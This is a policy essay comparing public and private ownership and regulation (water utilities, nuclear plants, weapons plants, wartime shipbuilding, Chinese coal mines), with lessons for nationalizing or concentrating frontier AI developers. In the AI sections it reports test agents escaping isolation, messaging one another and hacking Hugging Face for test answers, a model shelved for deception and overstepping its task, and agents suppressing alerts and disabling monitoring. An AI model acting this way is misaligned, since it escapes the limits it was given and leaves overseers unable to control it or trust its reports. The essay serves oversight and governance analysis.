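| Formal enforcement after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences in violations are small in absolute terms. In a typical year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking a clean air rule, and public ownership raised that share by roughly one percentage point. On average, a public water utility had one more health violation than a private one every 50 years, and one more failure to test or report every five or six years.

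The evidence on punishment is weaker because only the difference in fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the other two results still count because their records cover nearly every plant. That is reasonable for describing what American regulators did in those years, but less so for predicting what other regulators would do. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the clean air comparison to all kinds of large facilities, public ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They think this is probably because the facilities were too varied to compare.

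They attribute the gap to politics. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but the manager of a public one may need elected officials to raise rates or taxes. A public body also risks less by breaking the rules, because it has few competitors and a better chance of getting a penalty overturned. The regulator has little to gain from a fine that taxpayers will pay, and it can't credibly threaten to close down the US Navy, to use their example.

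The study doesn't test these motives directly. Public hospitals and utilities may also take on customers nobody else wants, so some of the gap may reflect harder work rather than weaker incentives. Konisky cautioned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that the results aren't a simple case for privatization, which can reduce accountability. Governments could instead give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

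### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

A private company can also be sheltered from competition. For most of the twentieth century, American electricity companies were local monopolies. State regulators set their prices to cover costs plus a return, so a badly run reactor did limited damage to profits. From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and about half the country's reactors passed to independent producers that sold power at market prices.

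Studies of this change compare price-regulated companies with companies exposed to the market, not public ownership with private ownership. Americans call the sellers "public utilities", but private investors owned most of the reactors before and after the sales.

Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) estimated the effect of the sales by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. She looked at fires, workers' radiation exposure, serious enforcement actions and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Her estimates were imprecise because such events are rare, but they suggested that safety improved.

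If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power for $35 a megawatt-hour and costs $15 a megawatt-hour to run, each day out of service costs its owner $480,000, before repairs. In a competitive market the owner bears that loss, whereas a price-regulated utility might recover much of it from customers. Hausman suspects that the risk of such losses led the new owners to improve maintenance, which would also explain why the sold reactors generated more electricity.

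Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reworked the analysis of initiating events to correct what they saw as problems with the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Half the sales had taken place by about 2001, so if new owners were maintaining reactors better, one would expect some sign of it before 2008. Hausman (2019) answered the criticisms in a two-page comment in the same journal.

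Neither side found that competition had made reactors less safe. The best summary is probably the cautious one in Hausman's 2011 working paper, that safety did not deteriorate and in some cases improved. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) points out that the industry also became more concentrated, until three companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity. A company with many reactors can apply what it learns at one to all the others, so some of any improvement could have come from having fewer owners rather than from competition.

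Hausman's explanation also depends on a strong regulator. An unsafe reactor loses money mainly because the NRC can shut it down. An owner that expects to close a plant soon also has less reason to pay for repairs. The regulator's work before a reactor opens may matter too. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors with longer operating licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences. This correlation can't show whether the reviewers found faults or their questions made operators more careful.

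### The weapons plants that regulated themselves

The NRC had no authority over most of the factories that made America's nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission, which also oversaw commercial reactors, had run these factories before the Department of Energy took them over. The government owned the sites and hired private contractors to operate them. The department decided what to produce, paid the contractors and judged whether they were working safely. By 1990 the complex had 17 major facilities and about 80,000 workers.

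In *DOE's Management and Oversight of the Nuclear Weapons Complex*, Rezendes (1990) told Congress on behalf of its auditors that the Department of Energy had put production ahead of safety. The department had paid contractors large bonuses even when their sites had serious safety and environmental problems. It also reimbursed them for certain fines, so they had much less financial reason to avoid them. It had too few technical experts to check the work itself, so it relied heavily on contractors to assure it that the sites were safe.

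Secrecy made outside checks harder. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Complex Cleanup* (1991), the department had long avoided telling the public about releases from the plants and their possible health effects. It had to accept, gradually and only in the second half of the 1980s, that the Environmental Protection Agency and the states could regulate its hazardous waste.

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores that trigger nuclear weapons. On 6 June 1989, nearly 100 federal agents raided the plant. The *Los Angeles Times* report *Nuclear Weapons Plant Target of Federal Raid* (1989) called it the Justice Department's first criminal investigation of such a facility. *Fifty for 150* (Young, 2026) recounts that staff had expected an FBI briefing on ecoterrorism. Plutonium work stopped that November, and the plant never made another core. In 1992, *Nuclear Weapons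 Complex*, a report by the congressional auditor GAO, described safety problems that still had to be resolved before a restart. Rockwell, the plant's former contractor, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes that year and paid $18.5 million.

By March 1990, after decades of putting production first, almost the whole complex had shut down, and the United States could make practically no new nuclear material for weapons. Rezendes estimated that fixing the problems would cost up to $155 billion, about 18 times the complex's annual budget.

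The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that private manufacturers also left toxic waste behind, so state ownership can't be the only cause. But private companies already had outside regulators while the state-owned weapons plants still largely regulated themselves.

The department later changed its bonus system so that safety, health and the environment would make up at least 51% of a contractor's evaluation. Congress created an independent safety board that could station inspectors at the sites, but the board could only recommend changes. Rezendes expected progress to be slow because the staff were used to putting production first and the department would have to compete for experts.

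### Why wartime ships broke in two

American shipbuilders also worked under extreme urgency during the Second World War, but investigators began looking into their failures within months. Private companies ran the yards, while the government ordered the ships and paid for most of the expansion. In 1936 only ten American yards could build ocean-going ships at least 400 feet long. By June 1943 there were 81, according to a Senate special committee's *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), and the government had spent $552 million on the new facilities.

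The Liberty ship was based on an old British design with riveted steel plates. American yards welded the plates instead, which saved time and weight, and a policy of "no changes" kept production moving. The government had good reason to hurry, because in the first half of 1942 the country was losing merchant ships faster than it could build them.

During the following winter, several welded ships fractured badly. In January 1943 the tanker Schenectady broke in two at its dock in Portland, Oregon. A government board reviewed 4,694 welded merchant ships, including Liberty ships and tankers, and found fractures in 970, according to TWI, a welding research organisation. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, which defends one of the main shipbuilders, notes that only 25 of them had a complete fracture.

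Poor welding seemed an obvious possible cause, since the fractures in the first two tankers had started at welded joints. To get better evidence, the Coast Guard ordered in November 1943 that samples of any broken plate removed during repairs go to the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. By July 1947 the laboratory had steel from 60 ships. *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949) reported on plates from 48 of those ships, which were of several types and came from several yards.

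The researchers cut small bars from the plates, notched them, brought them to different temperatures and broke them with a swinging pendulum. The less energy a bar absorbed, the more easily a crack would spread through that steel. Most of the plates had met the specifications for chemical content and ordinary strength. But plates in which fractures began were brittle around a notch at the temperature at which the ship had failed, while plates in which fractures stopped were generally less brittle.

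Each fracture the researchers examined started at a weak point such as the corner of a hatch, a ladder opening or a bad weld, and most happened in the cold. A crack in a riveted hull often stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can continue into the next one. A single shipyard would have had trouble discovering this, because it would have seen only a few of the fractures and its steel would usually have passed the required tests.

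The laboratory suggested repairs before it had all the samples. In May 1943 it recommended better welding and rounded corners, and in August it suggested barriers to stop cracks from spreading. Yards reinforced hatch corners and added riveted joints as barriers, and serious fractures became much less common. The standard design had spread the same weakness to thousands of ships, but it also let many yards use the same solution. Rules requiring tougher steel came only after the war.

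Argentina later let investigators examine a fractured foreign tanker, the Capitan. A letter introducing Williams and Meyerson's *Investigation of Fracture in the Tanker CAPITAN* reported that neither this failure nor later ones in American ships gave any reason to change the board's conclusions.

Building the ships quickly was probably still the right decision. About one welded ship in 190 fractured completely, and a long delay would have left the Allies short of cargo ships when they needed them most.

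### Routine violations and rare catastrophes

The shipyards' steel passed the required tests, but those tests didn't measure how notched steel behaved in the cold. Compliance records have the same limitation, since they show whether an organisation followed the rules but not whether the rules cover the worst danger.

Catastrophes are usually too rare for counting them to solve this problem. Suppose two groups of 50 reactors each run for 12 years. The risk of a major accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year in the safer group and 1 in 1,000 in the other. The expected number of major accidents over the 12 years is then 0.06 in the safer group and 0.6 in the other, and the chance that neither group has one is *e*^(−0.66), or about 52%. The accident record would therefore probably not show a tenfold difference in risk.

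Researchers usually count smaller events rather than disasters. Hausman acknowledges assuming that plants with more small problems are also more likely to have a disaster. This is reasonable when both have the same cause, such as poor maintenance, but small and large accidents can have different causes. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, for example, visiting managers congratulated the rig's crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work.

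Small events are also easy to miscount. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring made managers at French nuclear plants follow the rules for reporting safety events more closely but didn't make them take more care over safety. A closely watched plant might therefore report more events than an equally dangerous one that nobody was watching. In Konisky and Teodoro's study, public water utilities were more likely than private ones to fail to test or report, so the records could have missed some of their health violations.

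Competition also discourages small accidents more than large ones. A week's shutdown costs a reactor's owner money immediately, whereas a catastrophe may never happen while the current managers are in charge. Fewer shutdowns under competitive ownership are therefore weak evidence that the owner is doing enough to prevent a meltdown.

### What could carry over to AI

Konisky and Teodoro's findings probably apply to AI only in part. A town's water utility may break the rules because voters won't pay for new equipment. A government trying to win an AI race would be less likely to underfund its own developer. It might still be reluctant to punish that developer, especially if the army and other agencies depended on its models. Most of the public power plants and water utilities in the study belonged to local governments, so it is weaker evidence of how one federal agency would treat another.

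The study found the largest difference in testing and reporting. This is especially relevant to AI because an overseer can't act on problems it doesn't know about. A regulator of a state-owned developer could rely less on the developer's reports by running its own tests.

Evidence from nuclear power suggests that competition needn't make AI developers careless about problems that interrupt their sales. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to fix Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, because it couldn't sell the model while it was offline. But that incentive depends on someone finding the problem and being able to stop sales. The incentive is weaker for a model that a company uses only internally. It may also be weak for a developer that is about to run out of money, much as an owner has less reason to repair a reactor that will soon close.

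Of these cases, the weapons complex most resembles a secret government AI project. Such a project could avoid some of the weapons complex's mistakes by making contractors pay their own fines and by giving independent inspectors security clearance from the start. The inspectors would also need enough technical staff to work without relying on the contractors.

The shipbuilders' way of finding faults may be the easiest to copy. After a serious AI incident, a regulator could require the developer to keep the exact version of the model and records of what it did, and to send both to a shared laboratory. Investigators could compare failures across companies, including ones that each company had considered minor. They could also rerun the same model many times under different conditions, which nobody could do with a broken ship. Developers could then quickly correct the models on their own servers,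 but not copies they had already published.

The ship investigators could study steel from 60 ships, and most fractured ships survived. If the worst AI accidents are rare and very large, investigators will have to learn mainly from near misses. Developers can keep those private more easily than anyone could conceal a ship that had broken in two.

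## Would nationalizing the frontier developers make them safer?

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an OpenAI security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some people concluded that the developers of such systems should be publicly owned. "Nationalization" can mean anything from buying a company to telling its managers what to do, and its effect on oversight depends heavily on which form a government chooses.

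### From purchase to soft nationalization

A government could buy out a developer's shareholders or take their shares by law. Senator Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, would stop at half, while Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, and Ackerman complains that outsiders can't tell how dangerous the companies' work is. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman mused in March 2026 that it might be "better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

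Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would wait for the companies to fail before nationalizing them and splitting each in two. The research side would become a national laboratory answering to Congress, and the data centres would operate like a water or power utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, they point out, though none of these produces models that rival OpenAI's.

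This plan's weakness as a safety measure is that a developer would stay private as long as it made money, however dangerous its models were. Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and Google can pay for its models with advertising revenue, so the plan might never apply to either company.

Under another arrangement, the state owns the facilities and hires a contractor to run them. The United States made its nuclear weapons this way, and contractors still run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories. If the government applied this arrangement to AI, it would own the data centres and the weights and might well hire OpenAI to operate them. OpenAI's engineers could then keep training the same models for the same employer.

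Soft nationalization, which leaves the companies in private hands, is already under way.

### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, two AI policy researchers proposed the term "soft nationalization" for how they expected the US government to increase its control over AI developers. They listed thirteen groups of policies it might use, including monitoring developers, placing limits on their customers, setting security rules for their staff and buying shares. The researchers expected the government to use more of these policies as worries about national security grew, and to take over whole companies only as a last resort. They argued that companies such as Google were too big to buy and had built AI too deeply into the rest of their business for anyone to separate it cleanly.

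The researchers have so far been right about their main point. By the end of 2026 the government had cut off foreigners' access to one model, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another, set up reviews before release and discussed taking shares, but it had not taken over any frontier developer. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. Events moved faster than in the researchers' illustrative scenarios, the mildest of which began in 2027.

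They were less accurate about how it would happen. They pictured a government choosing a package of policies to suit each threat. In practice, Washington dropped Biden's reporting rules, then hurriedly returned to the subject after Mythos. According to the Cairo Review, controls may keep coming more from improvised responses to crises than from legislation.

The forecast also left open what the government would use its control for. In the Fable dispute, officials wanted a developer to be more careful, while in the Pentagon dispute they wanted one to drop its limits. A government with more control over developers can push them either way, so the growth of soft nationalization is not in itself evidence that AI is getting safer.

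A full takeover would probably need a shock. The Cairo Review suggests four shocks that could move the US government towards a takeover: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a training run that regulators find out about too late, military dependence on a model, and a Chinese breakthrough. The last two have little to do with safety, and a government that seized a developer because the military depended on its models would be reluctant to switch them off.

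### OpenAI's record in 2026

The best evidence on how a private developer behaves under pressure comes from OpenAI, and it points both ways.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, while the company was training models it did not plan to release. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people who handled it did not know how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and the agents soon escaped isolation again.

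About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which summarises the state's complaint. They were apparently looking for answers to the test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also got into four other services. OpenAI stopped the tests after a security alert on 19 July, more than seven weeks after the first internal sighting.

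California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had told the public about only 27. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

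The fines could be trivial. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each misled customer as a violation, for example, the total would be far higher. The state's request for a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it works probably matters more.

All this supports the case for nationalization less than it first appears to. The models were not for sale, and the failure was that a warning never reached the people who needed it. Public bodies fail in this way too. Schneier and Sanders cite spaceflight as an American public success, but in 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after a contractor's engineers had advised against it because of the cold. The officials who made the final decision did not know of that advice, and seven astronauts died.

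OpenAI also did some of what people hope a public owner would do. It paused part of its training for two weeks. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, it kept its largest planned run on hold after that. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

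Then, in September, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that tests had found a high level of deception and a tendency to go beyond the assigned task without asking. Dropping the model was a sacrifice, because many customers want models that can work without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that Astra was expected to be much better at this.

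OpenAI could also absorb the sacrifice, since it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and a successor to the shelved model came out in November. California was already investigating, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so another accident would have been expensive. A profit motive can therefore make a developer careful when it is under scrutiny, but such caution is voluntary. While OpenAI was pausing in August, Anthropic insisted that its own precautions were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

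### What a public owner could do better

A public laboratory with a fixed budget would not have to sell this year's model to pay for the next one, so it could hold back a worrying model for six months and lose only time. That would make its managers more willing to stop, but no better at noticing or judging danger. The benefit also depends on the terms of the budget, because if Congress renews it each year in return for visible progress, the managers again have a launch date to meet.

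Supporters also expect a state to guard the weights better. It can vet staff, put data centres behind military fences and use its spies to identify who is trying to break in. But governments lose secrets too. Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos. In 2016 and 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. These were files, as weights are, and other attackers soon used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Good security also doesn't require public ownership, since private American shipyards build nuclear submarines from classified designs.

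Public ownership most clearly helps when a government wants to end a programme altogether. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. The government owned the programme, so he had no shareholders to compensate and no company to fight in court. If some kinds of AI research turn out to be too dangerous for anyone to do, a president could stop that research more easily if it were already in a public laboratory.

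Making models accountable through openness conflicts with tight security. Schneier and Sanders want public models to be open and transparent, but anyone who can inspect a model's weights can also copy them. A government could still publish the training data, test results and incident reports while keeping the weights secret. This might be easier with a laboratory it owned, because a private developer, unlike a public laboratory, can claim that its trade secrets are property and demand compensation if the state publishes them.

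A takeover would not change the models themselves, so a model that deceived its testers before the government bought it would still deceive them afterwards. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues similarly that if companies designed AI to cheapen labour, it will do so under any owner. Meyerson (2026) recalls the socialist Michael Harrington's remark that "any idiot can nationalize a company" and that the hard part is making it serve society, which applies to safety too.

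### What could get worse

A state might race harder than a company, because companies want to beat their rivals but governments may see a rival's success as a threat to their survival. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity between teams means more risk. Suppose an American and a Chinese company compete, neither knows how capable it or its rival is, and their enmity is 0.6. With the model's other number set at 1, as before, the chance of disaster is 17%. If each government takes over its company and enmity rises to 1, the chance rises to 50%.

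Nationalization might also reduce the number of competitors. With five companies at an enmity of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 67%, and replacing them with two hostile governments would lower it. But that improvement would come entirely from having fewer competitors, which mergers between private companies could also achieve.

The Cairo Review warns that a formal takeover of AI developers by either the United States or China would confirm the other's suspicions. Chinese analysts already treat the ties between American developers and the NSA as proof of a state programme, and many Americans think the same about Chinese companies.

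The Soviet state owned its biological weapons programme and had full authority to stop it, but chose to expand it secretly after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and a Russian president did not admit the truth until 1992.

Sverdlovsk is an extreme case of the secrecy that surrounds military programmes, but secrecy would probably be the greatest drawback of nationalizing AI in a democracy too. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let in three outside researchers for six days, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The visit was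 short, and OpenAI could have refused it. OpenAI could not so easily have refused California's investigators, who seem to have learned of more than 50 incidents that the public had not heard about.

Neither check would work well on a classified federal project. The researchers would need security clearances and permission to publish. A state generally can't enforce its own business laws against a federal agency unless Congress has allowed it, so California would probably have no case. Congressional committees and internal inspectors would remain, but they also had access to the nuclear weapons plants, where safety was a secondary priority for decades. Nationalization could give the government more information about AI development but leave everyone else with less.

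Nationalization could also leave the government with fewer people who know how to judge the models. Schneier and Sanders would put researchers on civil service pay, and they accept that some would leave. Most federal employees earn less than $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI researchers can earn elsewhere. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, raises the related problem of tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people can't easily write down. An engineer's sense that a training run is going wrong is one example, and the government wouldn't acquire it by seizing the weights.

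Some departures might make the public laboratory safer by slowing it down. But the people who left could join a private or foreign rival, and the government would still have powerful models with fewer experts to test them. Hiring a contractor would get around the pay scales, but it would also bring back the problem at the weapons plants, where officials relied on the contractor's word about safety.

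Adam Thierer objects more broadly in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalization (equity stakes and profit-sharing). He argues that an economy finds out which ideas work through competition, and that if the government owns AI companies, officials will end up choosing the winning firms, techniques and uses. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

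This is only half convincing as an argument about safety. If competition helps developers find new capabilities faster than anyone learns to control them, losing some of it might be a benefit. But rival companies also try different safety methods, and an outsider can compare their results. Thierer's concern about free speech seems stronger. Many people now get their information from AI models, and a government that owned the main ones could shape the answers without passing a law that anyone could challenge.

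### Compensation and the Constitution

An American president would need authority from Congress to take over an AI company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not do this without such authority.

The Defense Production Act does not let the government take over and run companies, though people sometimes assume it does. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says that talk of using the act during the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened that impression. The original 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953.

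Congress could pass a new law to nationalize the developers, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners "just compensation." At OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion, buying it would cost nearly as much as the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. Senator Bernie Sanders would avoid paying by collecting the shares as a tax, which the companies would certainly challenge. Waiting for a developer to fail before taking it over, as Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest, would be far cheaper.

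The government might still owe compensation if it took only the weights. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that weights probably can't be copyrighted because a mathematical process produces them, not a human author. Developers therefore protect them as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court treated as private property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A rule that wipes out all of a property's value can automatically count as a taking. If a rule reduces the value by less, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

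Musser writes about laws that force companies to disclose information, but the same reasoning suggests that some forms of control are much cheaper than others. A government that published a developer's weights would destroy the secret and might owe the developer the secret's full value, whereas one that inspected the weights on a secure machine and told nobody else what it found would leave most of that value intact and might owe nothing. Courts have also sometimes excused the government from paying in an emergency. The law is unsettled, but examining a model seems legally easier for a government than taking ownership of it.

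These obstacles protect owners from arbitrary seizure, but they also give officials a reason to prefer informal pressure, which costs nothing and rarely reaches court. A company that complies with a request made by phone has no ruling to appeal, and the public may never learn what the official asked for.

### Who can halt a training run?

OpenAI owned its models in July and had the right to stop the tests. The tests continued because the people who could have stopped them did not understand what was happening. Halting a dangerous training run takes someone who knows about the danger, has the authority to act and can shut down the machines. Ownership provides only part of that authority. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint managers, who instruct engineers, and a warning from an engineer has to pass back up through the same people.

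| Arrangement | Who could order a halt | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Private developer | Its managers, or a regulator if the law allows | The regulator may hear about the danger too late |
| State holds most of the shares | Managers, under directors chosen by the state | Directors may want profits or national prestige |
| Public laboratory | Its director, the responsible minister or the president | The same people want the laboratory to succeed |
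| State-owned site run by a contractor | The agency or the contractor | The agency relies on the contractor's reports, and the contractor may earn bonuses for output |
| Soft nationalization | Whichever agency has a suitable power | Existing powers may cover sales but not training |

The last obstacle is serious in the United States. The order against Fable 5 restricted who could use a finished model, and the voluntary reviews take place shortly before release. Neither would have applied to the July tests, which involved models that OpenAI was using internally. The European Union's new powers are similarly limited. They cover models due for release in Europe, as a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu notes, but they do not extend to a training run in Texas.

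Cloud providers can stop a run without owning any part of the developer, because they control the machines. The Cairo Review expects them to become something like regulators, given Amazon's part in the Fable dispute. A government that bought a developer outright might still have to ask the cloud provider to shut down the machines. If it had authority over the provider, it might not need to own the developer.

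Congress has separated control from ownership before. In December 1917 the government began running the country's railways under a wartime law. The owners kept their property, received guaranteed payments and regained control in 1920. A law could similarly give an independent body the right to halt training at any large data centre, public or private. The law would have to name public laboratories explicitly, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no authority over most of the government's weapons plants.

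Whoever orders a shutdown will also need a reliable way to carry it out. A bill that Representative Lieu supports would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. AI agents could interfere with a shutdown. OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone. A public laboratory running the same agents would have the same problem, so it too would need shutdown controls on separate systems that the agents could not reach.

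## Are a few large developers easier to oversee than many?

Mergers, bankruptcies and rising costs can all reduce the number of frontier developers, whoever owns them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats a small number as an advantage, because international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. It compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have at most three manufacturers, with nuclear technology, where each type of controlled equipment has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

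### What a regulator gains and loses

Few people can evaluate a frontier model, so a regulator with 60 such experts could assign 12 to each of five developers but only about one to each of fifty. Large developers can also spread the cost of safety work over more customers. Testing that costs $200 million would take 1% of annual revenue at a developer earning $20 billion, but 20% at one earning $1 billion. When a new danger appears, a regulator can also get the heads of five companies onto one call more easily than the heads of fifty.

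With fewer developers, though, a regulator has less to compare. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic's defence rested on a comparison with other models. When a developer says a precaution is impossible, a regulator can also ask whether a competitor already takes it. A threat to close a developer is also less believable when there are few of them. If one of five equal developers has to shut, the other four can probably absorb its customers, but if one of two equal developers shuts, half the supply disappears.

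Many developers also make more independent attempts to solve safety problems. If each has a 30% chance of finding a reliable way to control very capable models, the chance that at least one of five working independently succeeds is 83%. But each extra developer is also another possible source of disaster. The benefit also depends on developers sharing what works and trying different approaches. Companies that hire one another's staff and read the same papers may all make the same mistake.

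Most safety researchers don't need to train a frontier model themselves. A government could therefore have only a few developers and pay many outside groups to study their models, which would preserve some of the variety without adding competitors to the race.

### China's small coal mines

China has tried concentrating its coal industry. In the mid-1990s it had roughly 80,000 coal mines, most of them small pits that townships, villages or private owners ran with little equipment. The government began closing tens of thousands of them in 1998, but many reopened when coal prices rose. Later campaigns had a more lasting effect. In Shanxi, a leading coal province, forced mergers that began in 2008 cut the number of mines from about 2,600 to about 1,050, and the number of mining companies from more than 2,200 to about 130. By early 2019, large mines produced nearly 80% of China's coal, according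 to the national coal safety administration.

In China, small coal mines had many more deaths per tonne than large ones. Official figures for 2006 give about 0.6 deaths per million tonnes in large state-owned mines, about 2 in other state-owned mines and nearly 4 in township and private mines. The rate for all mines fell from about 5 in 2002 to 0.06 in 2020, and yearly deaths fell from almost 7,000 to fewer than 230. Mine owners sometimes hid accidents, but Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, considers it almost impossible that the true improvement was not remarkable.

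Closing small mines explains only part of the fall. If every tonne in 2006 had come from a large state-owned mine, the national rate would have been about 0.6, still ten times the rate in 2020. The mines that stayed open must also have become much safer by this measure. Mergers may have helped with this too, because bigger companies could afford machinery and systems for draining explosive gas. But when machines replace half the miners, deaths per tonne can halve even if each remaining miner faces the same risk as before. The figures also don't separate the effect of size from that of ownership, since the large mines belonged to the state and most small ones didn't.

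Wright attributes some of the fall in deaths to economic development, labour market changes and the industry's better finances, but considers state policy central to its speed and size. Part of that policy worked through local officials' careers. Shi and Xi found in *Race to Safety* that coal deaths in a city rose and fell with deaths in other cities of the same province, but not with those across the provincial border. Officials within a province compete for the approval of the same superiors, so they may have worked harder on safety when their peers did well and relaxed when their peers did badly. A regulator that judged AI developers only against one another would have a similar problem, because no developer would stand out if all of them were careless.

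Concentration made mining deaths rarer, but large mines still had disasters. An explosion at the state-owned Sunjiawan mine killed 214 people in February 2005, and another at Tunlan, a modern state-owned mine in Shanxi, killed 78 in 2009.

The comparison with AI is weakest on which companies pose the most danger. China's small mines were the riskiest because their owners lacked money and skill. Small AI developers may lack these too, but the most dangerous capabilities usually appear first in the models of the largest and richest companies, and closing small developers would not change those models.

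### A single Western project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered the most concentrated case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies could handle very advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson examined how racing, security and the distribution of power would change if the US government either merged all Western efforts to build AGI or shut down all but the leading one.

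A single project would have no Western rivals to race against. But Hadshar and Davidson think this might improve safety only modestly, because regulation could also restrain several competing developers, and competition sometimes rewards safety. Companies look for flaws in one another's models, publish safety research to appear responsible and try to win customers who want reliable products.

Pooling Western chips might give the United States a longer lead over China and so more time to pause at a dangerous stage, much as a very large subsidy can make one developer more careful. However, China might respond by pooling its own chips, and the American project could become slow and bureaucratic. Politicians would also find it hard to stop the project if they had justified it as a way to beat China.

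The effect on security is also uncertain. Suppose each of three projects has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then about 27%, so a single project would be safer unless its chance of a theft rose above that. A single project would probably have better defences, but it would also attract more determined attacks. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to do more to keep weights from criminals and small states than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

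Forethought's main objection is to the power a single project would hold. It would have no competitor with both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct, and it could keep its best models to itself without losing customers. The president could also control one project more closely than several. A small group might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, and fewer outsiders would be able to discover this. The government could add checks, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but a later leadership could remove them. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good. The researchers stress that they could easily be wrong, and that a good version of either arrangement would be better than a bad version of the other.

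Critics have replied that every additional project is another chance to build an AI nobody can control, and that one such failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from uncontrollable AI below 10%, so this objection matters less to them than to many of their critics. Suppose a single project would raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 2% to 5%, and that losing control of AI would be just as bad as a dictatorship. Having a single project would then be worse overall if it cut the chance of losing control from 10% to 8%, but better if it cut that chance from 40% to 30%. Concentrated human power also matters less if humans are likely to lose control to AI anyway.

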